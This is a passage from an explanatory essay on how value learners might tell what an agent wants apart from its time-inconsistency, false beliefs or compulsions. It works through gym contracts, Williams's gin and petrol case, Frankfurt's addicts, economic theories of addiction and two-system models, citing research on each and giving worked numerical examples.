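The two agents should behave differently if the gym adds a contract that commits the member to exercise, at no extra charge. At the desk, the sophisticated person who wants to be fit values the contract at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, while the one with no use for gyms values it at −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. If the only other option is going home, then with β = 1 the first signs 73% of the time and the second 18%, so a few dozen visits would be enough to distinguish them.

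The two naive agents are harder to tell apart. The person who wants to be fit expects to exercise anyway, so they are indifferent between the contract and the ordinary card. The card-lover picks the ordinary card about 62% of the time.

Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on reducing the ambiguity by combining several environments, but that work assumes exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate's own theorems cover behaviour in one environment at a time, so they leave open whether a learner could succeed with several and how many it would need. The contract also helps only if the learner can assume that signing it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself, because someone who hates contracts would turn it down however much they wanted to be fit.

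### What economists found

Economists have studied nearly the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they use closely related mathematics and face the same identification problem.

The economists' usual model of time-inconsistency is simpler than the hyperbola. It gives rewards now, one period away, two periods away and so on the weights

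1, bδ, bδ², bδ³, …

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and b, which economists write as β, is an extra factor that multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate. An agent with b below 1 is present-biased. With b = 1/2 and δ = 1, the gym plan is worth −1 + (−16 + 30)/2 = 6 from the desk and −16 + 30/2 = −1 with the card in hand, so the agent abandons the plan in this model too.

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied a model of this type to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. They wanted to estimate b, δ and the b that a woman expects her later selves to have, which lets the model represent partial naivety. To separate the discounting from the rewards, they relied on exclusion restrictions, assumptions that some variable affects what happens later but not today's reward. For example, news that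 the gym will close next month changes the value of a membership, but presumably not how unpleasant today's workout is.

Fang and Wang stated that with enough such restrictions, almost all data sets their model could generate would determine all its parameters. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this proposition is empty. The model has more equations than unknowns, so if the proof's assumptions hold, the data sets it can generate are as small a part of all conceivable data sets as a line is of a plane. Fang and Wang's "almost all" allows a set of exceptions that small, and the exceptions include every data set the model can generate.

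Abbring and Daljord give an example in which three measurements each equal the sum of two unknown numbers. No amount of this data could determine the two numbers separately, yet the model counts as identified in Fang and Wang's sense. Abbring and Daljord also found that Fang and Wang's proof omits a condition it needs and draws a false conclusion in its last half-sentence.

The comment invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the mammography model is unidentified. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) think it may well be identified, in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They study only sophisticated agents, and begin with a result much like Skalse and Abate's. Without extra assumptions, any values of b and δ can fit a given record of choices exactly, because each pair can be matched with a set of rewards that would produce those choices.

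With two exclusion restrictions, they show that only a finite number of pairs remain, apart from some degenerate cases. In a three-period version, the agent in the second period discounts the third by bδ, so its choices then reveal that product. Separating b from δ also requires choices from the first period, when the agent looks two periods ahead and allows for what its next self will do.

In practice this works poorly. Abbring and colleagues found in simulations that they could estimate the product bδ precisely, but their separate estimates of b and δ were much less precise. The product is 0.54 for a person with b = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and also for one with b = 0.9 and δ = 0.6. The first is strongly present-biased while the second is mainly impatient, and a learner would need to tell them apart to correct for the bias.

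Even procrastination is poor evidence of present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who decides each day whether to do a task before a deadline, when the net benefit varies randomly each day. They prove that if the chance of finishing, among those who haven't yet finished, never falls as the deadline approaches, then any degree of present bias, including none, can explain the data. This holds whether people are sophisticated or fully naive about their bias.

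A consistent person may delay a task simply because it might be easier tomorrow. Suppose a form is due by the third day, and the effort of filling it in is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 each day. A perfectly patient, consistent person does it on the third day if it is still undone, with an average effort of 0.5. This person therefore does it on the second day only if the effort is below 0.5, and on the first day only if it is below 0.375. If the form is still undone, the chance of finishing it is 37.5% on the first day, 50% on the second and 100% on the third, which looks just like putting things off until the last minute.

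Abbring and colleagues conclude that economists should look for reversals directly, or for people who pay to restrict their own later choices. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives the example of hiring a trainer to force oneself out of bed at 6am, which a consistent person would never need to do. Beth's detour and the gym contract are evidence of the same kind. This suggests that test environments should include ways for an agent to restrict its own later choices. But a fully naive agent sees no need for them, so the learner has to look for the agent's broken plans instead.

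### Which agent shows what the person wants?

A designer who sets the rewards in the gym example knows what they are, but still has to choose a discount function to work out the best action. Evans and colleagues treat what the agent wants as its utilities before discounting, so they count the discount parameter k as part of the planner, along with the agent's mistakes. On that view, Alice wants the café. Skalse and Abate are more cautious. They say that once preferences change over time, it becomes ambiguous what it means for one policy to be better than another, and they ask whether the "best" policy for someone with a gym card is to exercise or to go home.

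The resolute agent carries out its plan, but that plan depends on when the agent starts. If it starts with the card already in hand, perhaps as a gift, it goes home, because exercising was never worth it from that starting point. So if we take the resolute agent's behavior to show what the person wants, we give priority to whichever starting moment the designer chose.

The sophisticated agent takes its later self into account, yet it doesn't get what it most wanted at the desk, which was to buy the card and exercise. The naive agent acts on what it prefers at each moment, and it neither gets fit nor saves the fee.

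One argument for the person's view at the desk is that they favour exercise both beforehand and afterwards, and object only at the moment of doing it. The reply is that they bear the cost of 16 at that moment, and at the other times they are favouring a cost that falls on their exercising self. Willingness to pay doesn't settle the matter either. At the desk, the sophisticated person would pay up to 1 extra for a contract that forces them to exercise, but once bound by it, they would pay up to 1 to get out.

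Most people would probably side with the gym plan made at the desk. They might not side with a plan to work sixteen hours a day for a month, which the person drops on the third day. Both plans have a cost now and a benefit later. The first seems wise and the second foolish because of views about health, work and how to live, which aren't in the discount formula. A learner can't get those views from the behaviour of an agent whose designer left them out.

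The choice also affects the scores. If a learner sends this person to buy the card and exercise, the result is worth 13 without discounting and 1 from the desk. Once the person is in the gym with the card, the rest of the plan is worth −1 to them.

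## Can a learner separate what an agent wants from what it wrongly believes?

Some people plan well and know what they want, but are wrong about the facts. Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and External Reasons*, imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams argued that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. But if he does drink it, we explain this by saying that he wanted gin and believed the liquid was gin, just as we would if he had been right. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, calls Williams's paper one of the most influential in ethics.

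To turn the case into a test environment, a designer can put petrol in a glass and give the man planted values of 10 for drinking gin, −100 for drinking petrol and 0 for not drinking. The man believes with probability 0.95 that the glass holds gin, so drinking has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 for him, and he drinks. A learner that is given the true contents and assumes he knows them too will infer that he likes petrol. If he chooses by the Boltzmann rule, the learner's estimate of his value for drinking petrol will eventually reach +4.5, although the planted value is −100.

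A different choice can expose the error. Suppose someone offers the man a perfect test of the glass before he drinks. With the test, he would drink only if the glass held gin, so his expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. That is 5 more than he expects without the test, so he would pay up to 5 for it. A petrol-lover who already knows what is in the glass would pay nothing.

The offer doesn't separate every pair of explanations, however. Each of these four people values drinking from the glass at 4.5:

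| Belief that the glass holds gin | Value of gin | Value of petrol | Would pay for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | −100 | 5 |
| 50% | 19 | −10 | 5 |
| 100% | 4.5 | −100 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

The man who is certain he has gin refuses the test, and so does the petrol-lover. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to label the glass "petrol" and see who still drinks. The people in the top two rows would pay the same for the test, because a 5% chance of losing 100 is the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing 10. But they would pay different amounts for a sealed bottle they knew to be gin, which is worth 10 to one and 19 to the other.

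### Agents that cannot see the state they are in

An ordinary MDP has no room for the man's mistake, because it assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds a list of observations and a rule for how probable each observation is in each state. The agent holds a belief, which is a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after an observation o:

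P(s | o) ∝ P(s) × P(o | s)

Suppose the man sniffs the glass and notices a smell that is twice as likely to come from petrol as from gin. The odds of petrol double from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, so its probability rises from 5% to 9.5%. Drinking is now worth −0.48, so he puts the glass down. Textbook POMDPs often include an action whose only use is to gather information. In the Tiger problem, the running example in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025), an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. The agent can listen before opening either door, just as the man can test the glass before drinking.

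*Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that the belief summarises everything in the agent's past that matters for choosing well, so a designer can treat the belief as the state and plan as in an ordinary MDP. But exact planning is extremely hard even when the agent has a fixed time limit, and without a limit no algorithm can solve every case. This is a good reason to keep these test worlds small.

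The designer of such an environment has to give the agent a starting belief as well as a reward function, and the learner has to infer both. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that if the learner's model leaves out something the agent is unsure about, the inferred reward may include the effects of the agent's beliefs. The +4.5 reward inferred for petrol is an example.

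Williams pointed out that we can describe the man as wanting gin or as wanting to drink what is in this bottle. The designer faces the same choice when deciding what to reward. A learner whose only states are "drank from the glass" and "did not drink" can't represent the right answer, that he wants gin, whatever it assumes about his beliefs.

### The closed noodle shop

In the neighbourhood that Evans and colleagues drew, Beth took the long way to the vegetarian café, apparently to avoid the doughnut shop. But if the noodle shop on her route was closed, and the learner has no information about whether she knew that, her route has another possible explanation, which is that she went that way for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café.

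The program by Evans and colleagues infers Beth's belief about the noodle shop along with her utilities. This gives a joint posterior, which is a probability for each combination of what she believes and what she wants. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, her route is most plausible when she also likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, how much she likes noodles doesn't affect how plausible the route is.

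In a made-up version, the detour has a probability of 80% if she likes noodles and thinks the shop is open, and 20% otherwise, when only temptation or noise could explain it. If the four combinations start out equally likely, seeing the detour changes their probabilities to these:

| | Thinks the shop is open | Thinks it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes noodles | 57% | 14% |
| Doesn't like noodles | 14% | 14% |

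The learner now assigns a 71% probability to her liking noodles. If it then learns that she knew about the closure, the probability returns to its initial 50%. A learner that stored only the 71% couldn't make this correction. A designer could distinguish the explanations by putting a sign at the start of her walk saying that the noodle shop is closed. She would then still have a reason to go that way if she was avoiding doughnuts, but not if she wanted noodles.

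People's explanations also depended on what they thought the walker knew. Evans and colleagues told one group of volunteers that the walker had accurate knowledge, and showed them earlier trips to the café. This group rated explanations involving temptation highest. Other volunteers got neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk to the second doughnut shop and 40 for Beth's detour. They favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. One suggested that Alice hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop. The program's top three explanations for each walk matched these volunteers'. It ranked temptation lower because temptation produces these routes only within a narrow range of utilities, whereas ignorance produces them under many.

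*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the joint inference of goals and beliefs for an agent whose beliefs change at every step, but then assumes that the agent has perfect knowledge. This assumption helps when the observer knows less than the agent. For example, a bystander who saw the man drink could reasonably infer that the glass held gin. But if the bystander already knows that the glass holds petrol, the same assumption leads to the wrong conclusion that the man wants to drink petrol.

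### Wrong ideas about how the world works

An agent can also know where it is and be wrong about what its actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied people who act sensibly on a mistaken model of the world's dynamics, such as a driver who skids on an icy road after braking as if it were dry. The learner first observes a person doing tasks whose rewards it already knows. It searches for the dynamics under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal, then uses those dynamics to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

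The main simulated test used a 7-by-7 grid with 49 tasks, one for each possible target square, and 1,000 demonstrations per task. Reddy and colleagues scrambled the simulated user's idea of the controls, so that the user might press "left" and move down. Their method identified this confusion well when the scrambling was the same in every square, but much less well when it varied from square to square.

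The learner became more accurate as the number of tasks increased. With a single task, it could explain any behaviour by assuming that the user expects every button to lead straight to the target. Tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the user's behaviour in all of them.

Reddy and colleagues then gave the inferred beliefs to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered accurate rewards from the confused user's behaviour. It failed when they instead assumed that the user understood the controls. Inferring rewards and beliefs at the same time, with a variant of an earlier method, beat random guessing but did much worse than learning the beliefs first. They report in a footnote that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

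They also tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they were playing as if the game were slower than it was. An assistant then converted each keypress into the action that would best produce what the player seemed to expect. Players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

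This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it had found the players' beliefs. The assistance cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower game is probably easier for anyone. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too much work. Such a player wouldn't learn anything from being told about gravity. For the simulated users, the researchers could check the inferred belief against the one they had planted, but they had no such check for the 12 players.

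### Beliefs hidden in people's preferences

Later work studied the problem in learners that ask people to choose between two short clips of behaviour. In the usual model, people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. A chess player may prefer a clip in which one side captures the other's queen, but only because they expect the capture to help that side win.

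Their model scores a clip by its "bootstrapped return":

rewards during the clip + V(final state)

V is the total reward the person expects from then on, and this expectation may be wrong. The learner estimates the rewards and V separately, so a mistaken belief about the future can change V without changing the estimated rewards. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels out, and the choice between them depends only on the rewards.

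Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under three assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences among endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The third is that, in this imagined future, the starting state has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. If a reward function and V together fit all of the person's preferences between clips, that reward function ranks the endless futures correctly, even if the imagined future is badly wrong.

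A test of this used two simulated people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One believes the robot can go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so this person thinks the other corners are close to the goal. The two make different choices, but the learner recovered the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when the clips ended in the same place.

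Both simulated people chose by the same formula that the learner assumed. People might instead judge each move by how far it falls short of what they think is the best move. Marklund and Van Roy show that if such people are wrong about the world, neither the bootstrapped model nor the alternatives in their paper will generally recover the right rewards.

The usual model does badly even when people follow the bootstrapped formula. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's follow-up, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), proves that a learner using the usual model, given unlimited comparisons of single steps, will learn V and mistake it for the reward. For example, a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and eat them for their health. An assistant that misses this will cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

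The consequences can be much worse than an unwanted dinner. Marklund and colleagues construct a world where the agent must pass through a state it dislikes to reach a valuable goal, and must then wait a long time before trying again. The disliked state is a bit like the waiting room of a doctor who is rarely available. If the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough, a learner that even slightly confuses reward with V will choose to stay in the disliked state forever, which is the worst possible outcome for the person.

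### When can a learner recover both?

Behaviour alone provides far too little information to determine beliefs and rewards together, so the learner needs other information or assumptions. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers in a world with ten states and two actions: one discount factor, 10 rewards and 200 probabilities that the agent assigns to what happens next. Complete knowledge of the agent's policy supplies only 10 numbers from which to work them out. Bellot and colleagues likewise find that an agent's behaviour only partly determines its model of the world.

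A learner that knows an agent's rewards may be able to infer the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how each server thought the direction of a serve would affect the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that the servers' poor choices came from distorted beliefs. But a server who enjoys hitting serves down the middle would look like one who overrates them, so the conclusion depends on servers caring only about winning. The method of Reddy and colleagues also applies the inferred beliefs to tasks with unknown rewards, which requires the beliefs to stay the same across tasks.

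If the learner knows the beliefs instead, it may be able to infer the rewards. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew what they believed could credit the praise to grasping. Lang and Forré describe what a person sees in terms of features, such as "the ball is grasped", and assume that the person's rating is

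the sum over features of (how strongly the person believes the feature is present) × (how much they like it)

The learner can provably recover the person's values if the person's beliefs vary enough. The beliefs the person forms across all observations must span every combination of features that can occur in that world.

In the gin case, the learner can work out how much the man values each liquid only if his confidence varies from glass to glass. Suppose the learner is given his ratings and how sure he is about each glass. He rates a glass that he is 95% sure holds gin at 4.5, and one that he thinks is equally likely to hold gin or petrol at −45. These ratings give two equations in two unknowns, and the only solution is 10 for gin and −100 for petrol. If every glass looked the same to him, the learner would have only one equation, however many glasses he rated.

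Nobody has an exact list of the features a person thinks in, but Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and the beliefs it contains vary enough. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test this.

When the learner sees actions instead of ratings, it can't recover the agent's rewards just by knowing the agent's beliefs, because many reward functions fit the same policy. Rawat and Rust describe one remedy, which is to know the discount factor and fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In the gin case, the anchor would be not drinking, with its reward set to 0. But if declining a drink embarrasses the man and its true reward is −3, the learner will overrate drinking by 3 while still predicting his behaviour perfectly.

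Economists usually specify people's beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the probabilities people assign match the real ones. People can still be unlucky under this assumption. If 5% of such glasses hold petrol, as the man believes, a learner that allowed for what he couldn't see would understand him, but it would misread him if half of them did. Rawat and Rust warn that IRL methods which learn directly from records of what happened, without modelling the world, implicitly make the same assumption.

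*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) covers narrower problems in which an agent gathers evidence until it decides to stop, as the man would if he kept sniffing the glass before making up his mind. The learner there doesn't need to know how reliable the agent's observations are. The paper also describes an older method for POMDPs that gives the learner a record of the agent's beliefs alongside its actions, so the learner doesn't have to infer those beliefs.

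### When the belief creates the desire

The man still wants gin after he is told that his glass holds petrol, so there is still a desire for the learner to recover. But Williams also held that a desire gives a person no reason to act on it if it exists only because of a false belief.

Suppose a woman fasts every year because she believes that God commands it. People disagree about whether beliefs like hers are true, but the designer of a test environment can stipulate that hers is false. If the designer gives her a reward for obeying God, a learner that corrects the belief will advise her to eat, but if the reward is for fasting itself, correcting the belief doesn't change the advice. She behaves the same way under either reward as long as she holds the belief.

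A third possibility is that her rewards depend on what she believes. Fasting might be worth +5 to her as worship. Without the belief, it might be worth −2 because she would only be hungry, or +1 because her family has always done it. Williams argued that a person's motivations aren't fixed, since finding out that a belief is false, or imagining an outcome more vividly, can remove desires and create new ones. What she would want without her faith may therefore depend on how she lost it, for example after reading a book or after a bereavement.

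None of the methods above allows for this, because they assume a single reward function that stays the same while the beliefs vary. Marklund and Van Roy's proof also requires that function to rank futures correctly whatever the person expects to happen. A designer could give the simulated agent a separate reward function for each belief, and a learner might infer the woman's present belief and rewards exactly, but it still wouldn't know which rewards to use after correcting her belief. Asking her may not help. While she believes, she would probably refuse a pill that took away her faith, and after losing it she might refuse one that gave it back.

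## How can a compulsion be modelled as something other than a strong desire?

The man with the glass of petrol would put it down if he knew what was in it, but an addict may know exactly what is in the syringe, wish not to use it, and use it anyway. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) describes three addicts who have the same physical condition and give in to every craving. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and tries everything that might break it, but always fails. The willing addict is delighted with it and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. The wanton addict may want both to take the drug and to avoid it, but doesn't care which desire he acts on.

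Frankfurt explained the difference using desires about desires. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, and Frankfurt called this want a second-order volition. Wanting to have a desire is not enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting to take it.

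Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that neither addict controls what he does, and that the two differ in whether their actions express who they are. A designer of test environments can use them as a matched pair. But an ordinary reward function assigns only one number to taking the drug and one to refusing it. As with the smoker, a learner that assumes the addicts are roughly rational will mistake the compulsion for a strong desire.

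Frankfurt's descriptions suggest that the willing addict would act to strengthen a fading craving, while the unwilling addict acts to weaken his craving and the wanton addict does neither. The designer could model this by making the strength of the craving part of the state and adding actions that change it, such as entering a clinic. Giving the agent an extra number for how much it likes its craving wouldn't help unless that number affected what the agent did.

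Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, though, and didn't claim that second-order volitions show what is good for someone. He thought people could form these volitions capriciously, and that the volitions could conflict with each other. A designer who uses them as the planted values is making a further assumption.

### Two economic theories of the same habit

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat the addict as someone with stable preferences who carries out a consistent plan. The person's utility at any moment is

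u(y, c, S)

where c is the amount of the drug, y is everything else they consume, and S is a stock of past use. In the simplest version, S grows with each dose and fades at a rate δ:

change in S = c − δS

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if using more of it now leads that person to use more later. In their model this happens when

(σ + 2δ) × P > H

Here σ is the person's impatience, P is how much each unit of past use adds to the appeal of another dose, and H is how fast the harm from past use accelerates. With P = 1, H = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, a person is potentially addicted if σ is above 0.1. The same drug can therefore addict an impatient person but not a patient one, even though neither makes a mistake by their own standards.

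Becker and Murphy's theory explains why strong addictions end abruptly, since a high level of use is only worth maintaining if it is going to continue. It also explains how a temporary period of stress can lead someone to use enough that they stay addicted after the stress ends.

Becker and Murphy compare addicts who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. They take both to mean that the person will change once the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks. A rational smoker might try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, in search of an easier way to stop. This makes it hard to recognise an unwilling addict by his failed attempts to quit, since Becker and Murphy's rational addict makes them too.

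*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) assumes that addicts' drug use is often a mistake. Experience with the drug makes people sensitive to cues, such as the street where they used to buy it, and these cues trigger mistaken use. The paper also assumes that addicts understand this weakness and manage it. In its model, a person in a "cold" mode weighs all the consequences of an action, including the risk of meeting a cue. A cue can switch the person into a "hot" mode, in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences.

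The two theories disagree about what a value learner should infer from the same behaviour. On Becker and Murphy's theory, someone who takes a drug whenever they pass a certain street must prefer taking it to refusing it, once all the effects are counted. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but say they would be even unhappier if someone kept the drug from them. On Bernheim and Rangel's theory, the doses taken in the hot mode aren't evidence of any preference. The theories also have different implications for policy. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* points out that if Becker and Murphy are right, a government should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to other people.

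That paper also tested whether smokers look ahead, using cigarette taxes that had been passed but had not yet taken effect, and found that consumption fell after the taxes were announced. This is evidence against models in which smokers never think about the future. It doesn't rule out Bernheim and Rangel's addict, who looks ahead at least in the cold mode, or a sophisticated agent with a present bias, who also looks ahead. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, uses such an agent to explain why many former addicts follow a bright-line rule, treating one lapse as the start of a full relapse. In Dong's model, heavy past use traps the person in excessive use, while someone with little past use can escape the trap only by following such a rule. A designer who plants this agent's values has to choose between points of view, as in the gym example.

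### Paying to avoid the cue

Suppose a dealer rings the doorbell on half of all days. Two simulated agents both take the drug when the bell rings. On the other days no drug is available, and they work, which is worth 3 to each of them. For the compelled agent, the designer sets the drug's value at −5, and the bell switches off the agent's planner. For the other agent, the enthusiast, the drug is worth 5 and the planner works normally.

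The compelled agent's average day is worth (−5 + 3)/2 = −1, and the enthusiast's is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Their daily routines don't distinguish them, but the designer can add a library where the dealer never comes, so that either agent can go there and be certain of a day of work worth 3. The compelled agent would give up as much as 4 a day in value to go there, while the enthusiast would be worse off by 1 a day even without giving up anything for access.

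A learner that assumes rational planning and fixed values for the drug and work can't explain the compelled agent's payment. If the agent prefers the drug to work when the bell rings, it has no reason to pay to miss the bell. The learner could explain the payment by supposing that the bell changes the value of work. For a third agent, the sufferer, the bell causes a craving that makes work worth −7 that day, while the drug is worth −5. Taking the drug is then the better of two bad options, which is close to Becker and Murphy's picture of an unhappy addict. Like the compelled agent, the sufferer has an average day worth −1 and would pay up to 4 for the library.

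The designer can distinguish the sufferer from the compelled agent by offering a time lock for the front door. An agent with the lock hears the bell but can't reach the dealer.

| Agent | Drug, after the bell | Work, after the bell | Gain from the library | Gain from the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled | −5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Enthusiast | 5 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Sufferer | −5 | −7 | 4 | −1 |

The lock helps the compelled agent because work is still worth 3 to it after the bell. Most real addicts are probably somewhere between the compelled agent and the sufferer, because a craving is unpleasant even for someone who is glad they couldn't act on it. The lock is worth having as long as a day with the lock is better than a day on the drug.

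All this requires the compelled agent to foresee its own compulsion. An agent that doesn't foresee it expects to ignore the bell and keep working, because work is worth 3 and the drug −5. It therefore expects a day to be worth 3 both at home and at the library, and won't give up anything to move. The enthusiast won't either. Both stay at home and take the drug on half of all days, so the test fails to tell them apart, even though the compelled agent loses an average of 4 a day. The naive gym-goer had the same problem with the contract.

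The payment is hard to interpret if the agent only partly foresees that it will give in. A compelled agent that expects to give in with probability q when the bell rings will pay up to 4q. If a learner finds that an agent will pay up to 1, the drug might be worth −5 to an agent that expects to give in a quarter of the time, or 1 to an agent that knows it will always give in. If the library charged 2 a day, the first agent would be better off going and the second would be better off at home. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the problem by assuming that addicts understand their susceptibility. That is presumably truer of someone on their fifth attempt to quit than of a teenager.

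Another test works even if the agents lack foresight: the designer could leave the drug on the kitchen table on a day when the bell doesn't ring. The enthusiast would take it, while the compelled agent would go on working. But this test requires knowing what counts as a cue, and for a real addict the sight of the drug may well be one. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a later theory of such choices, characterises its model by conditions that combine people's choices with other kinds of data. A designer can mark the cued choices in the record, but those marks give the learner much of what it was supposed to infer.

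### Two systems in one agent

In Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, the person doesn't deliberate at all. Alexander Peysakhovich's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* lets deliberation continue, at a price. It borrows the psychologists' distinction between system 1, which is fast and automatic, and system 2, which is slow and calculating. Each has its own reward function, as in this example of a person on a diet:

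| | Doughnut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System 2 | −1 | 1 |

The agent picks the action with the highest value of

r₂(a) − ψ × ( r₁(a*) − r₁(a) )

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reward functions and a* is the action that system 1 favours. The second part is the effort of overriding system 1, and ψ sets how hard that is. The doughnut scores −1 and the kale scores 1 − ψ, so the agent chooses the doughnut if ψ is above 2.

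System 1 also discounts the future more steeply. Peysakhovich's experiments use a factor of 0.6 per step for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2. When the agent chooses today what to eat tomorrow, it orders kale if ψ is below 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. An agent with ψ = 3 therefore eats a doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow, as a time-inconsistent agent would.

Peysakhovich extended the model to MDPs and tested it on a grid containing a doughnut and a kale smoothie, with ψ = 5. The agent starts in a corner and detours around the doughnut to reach the kale. The size of the detour depends on what system 1 predicts. In the naive version, system 1 always expects to control the agent from the next step onwards, so every step away from the doughnut requires effort and the agent keeps well clear of it. In the sophisticated version, system 1 correctly predicts that the agent will resist, and the agent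 passes one square away from the doughnut.

Peysakhovich then generated 50 noisy walks from each kind of agent, gave three learners the true discount rates, and had each search for the rewards that made the walks most probable. The learner that assumed a rational agent inferred that both agents like doughnuts, because an agent that starts near the doughnut eats it. Given the choice, it would give either agent a doughnut rather than nothing. The two learners with the correct model found that only system 1 likes doughnuts.

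When learners assumed the wrong kind of two-system agent, the one with the sophisticated model still got the naive agent's order of preferences right, but the one with the naive model failed on the sophisticated agent, much as the rational learner had. So a two-system model wasn't enough by itself to prevent the mistake.

The right answer in this experiment is r₂. Peysakhovich sees an advantage over hyperbolic discounting, since nobody has to choose between the person's present and future selves if system 2's reward function is the person's true one. That is a strong assumption, because system 2 could plan a dangerous crash diet as carefully as a sensible one, and the impulse to eat would then be the better guide to what is good for the person.

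Frankfurt's unwilling addict corresponds to an agent whose ψ is so high that system 2 never prevails. Such an agent would act as if it had only r₁, except where system 1 was indifferent, so a designer who wants a learner to recover the agent's values, r₂, has to include some choices that don't involve temptation.

People also use their slower judgement to influence the algorithms that learn from them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much foresight this takes. In the model, a user's system 2 decides whether to open what a platform offers, and system 1 decides how long to stay. The platform tries to maximise that time. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting.

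Suppose this person would listen to the singer for 30 minutes on average and to the calm music for 10, but the singer is worth 8 to them and the calm music 10. If they play whatever comes up, the platform gets more listening time by offering the singer. To make the calm music the better offer for the platform, they have to refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time, and they give up 8 each time they do. The platform also starts out unsure which type of user it has, so if enough of its users really do want the singer, occasional refusals won't change what it offers first.

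Shirali proves that in this situation the person refuses the singer only if their effective horizon is longer than

r(calm) / ( r(calm) − r(singer) )

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the person's discount factor per interaction. Here the threshold is 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions. If the singer were worth 9, the threshold would be 10, because the person would gain less from steering the platform. A person whose horizon is longer than the threshold loses only a fixed amount while the platform adjusts, but a person with a shorter horizon keeps playing the singer, and their loss keeps growing.

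A button that takes the user a little effort to press can lower the threshold. If that effort is set at 0.5, Shirali's formula gives a threshold of about 3.9 interactions instead of 5. The user can press the button to show their type and still play the singer a little under a third of the time, instead of refusing every time.

These theorems assume that users know their own rewards and that the platform knows the users' strategies. The temptation is also mild compared with an addiction, because system 2 can always decline to start. If the singer had a negative value, the threshold would be below 1 and every user would refuse. Still, the model lets a designer separately set how much an item is worth to a person and how long it holds their attention. A learner that infers value from minutes watched will recover only the second quantity.

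### The heroin model

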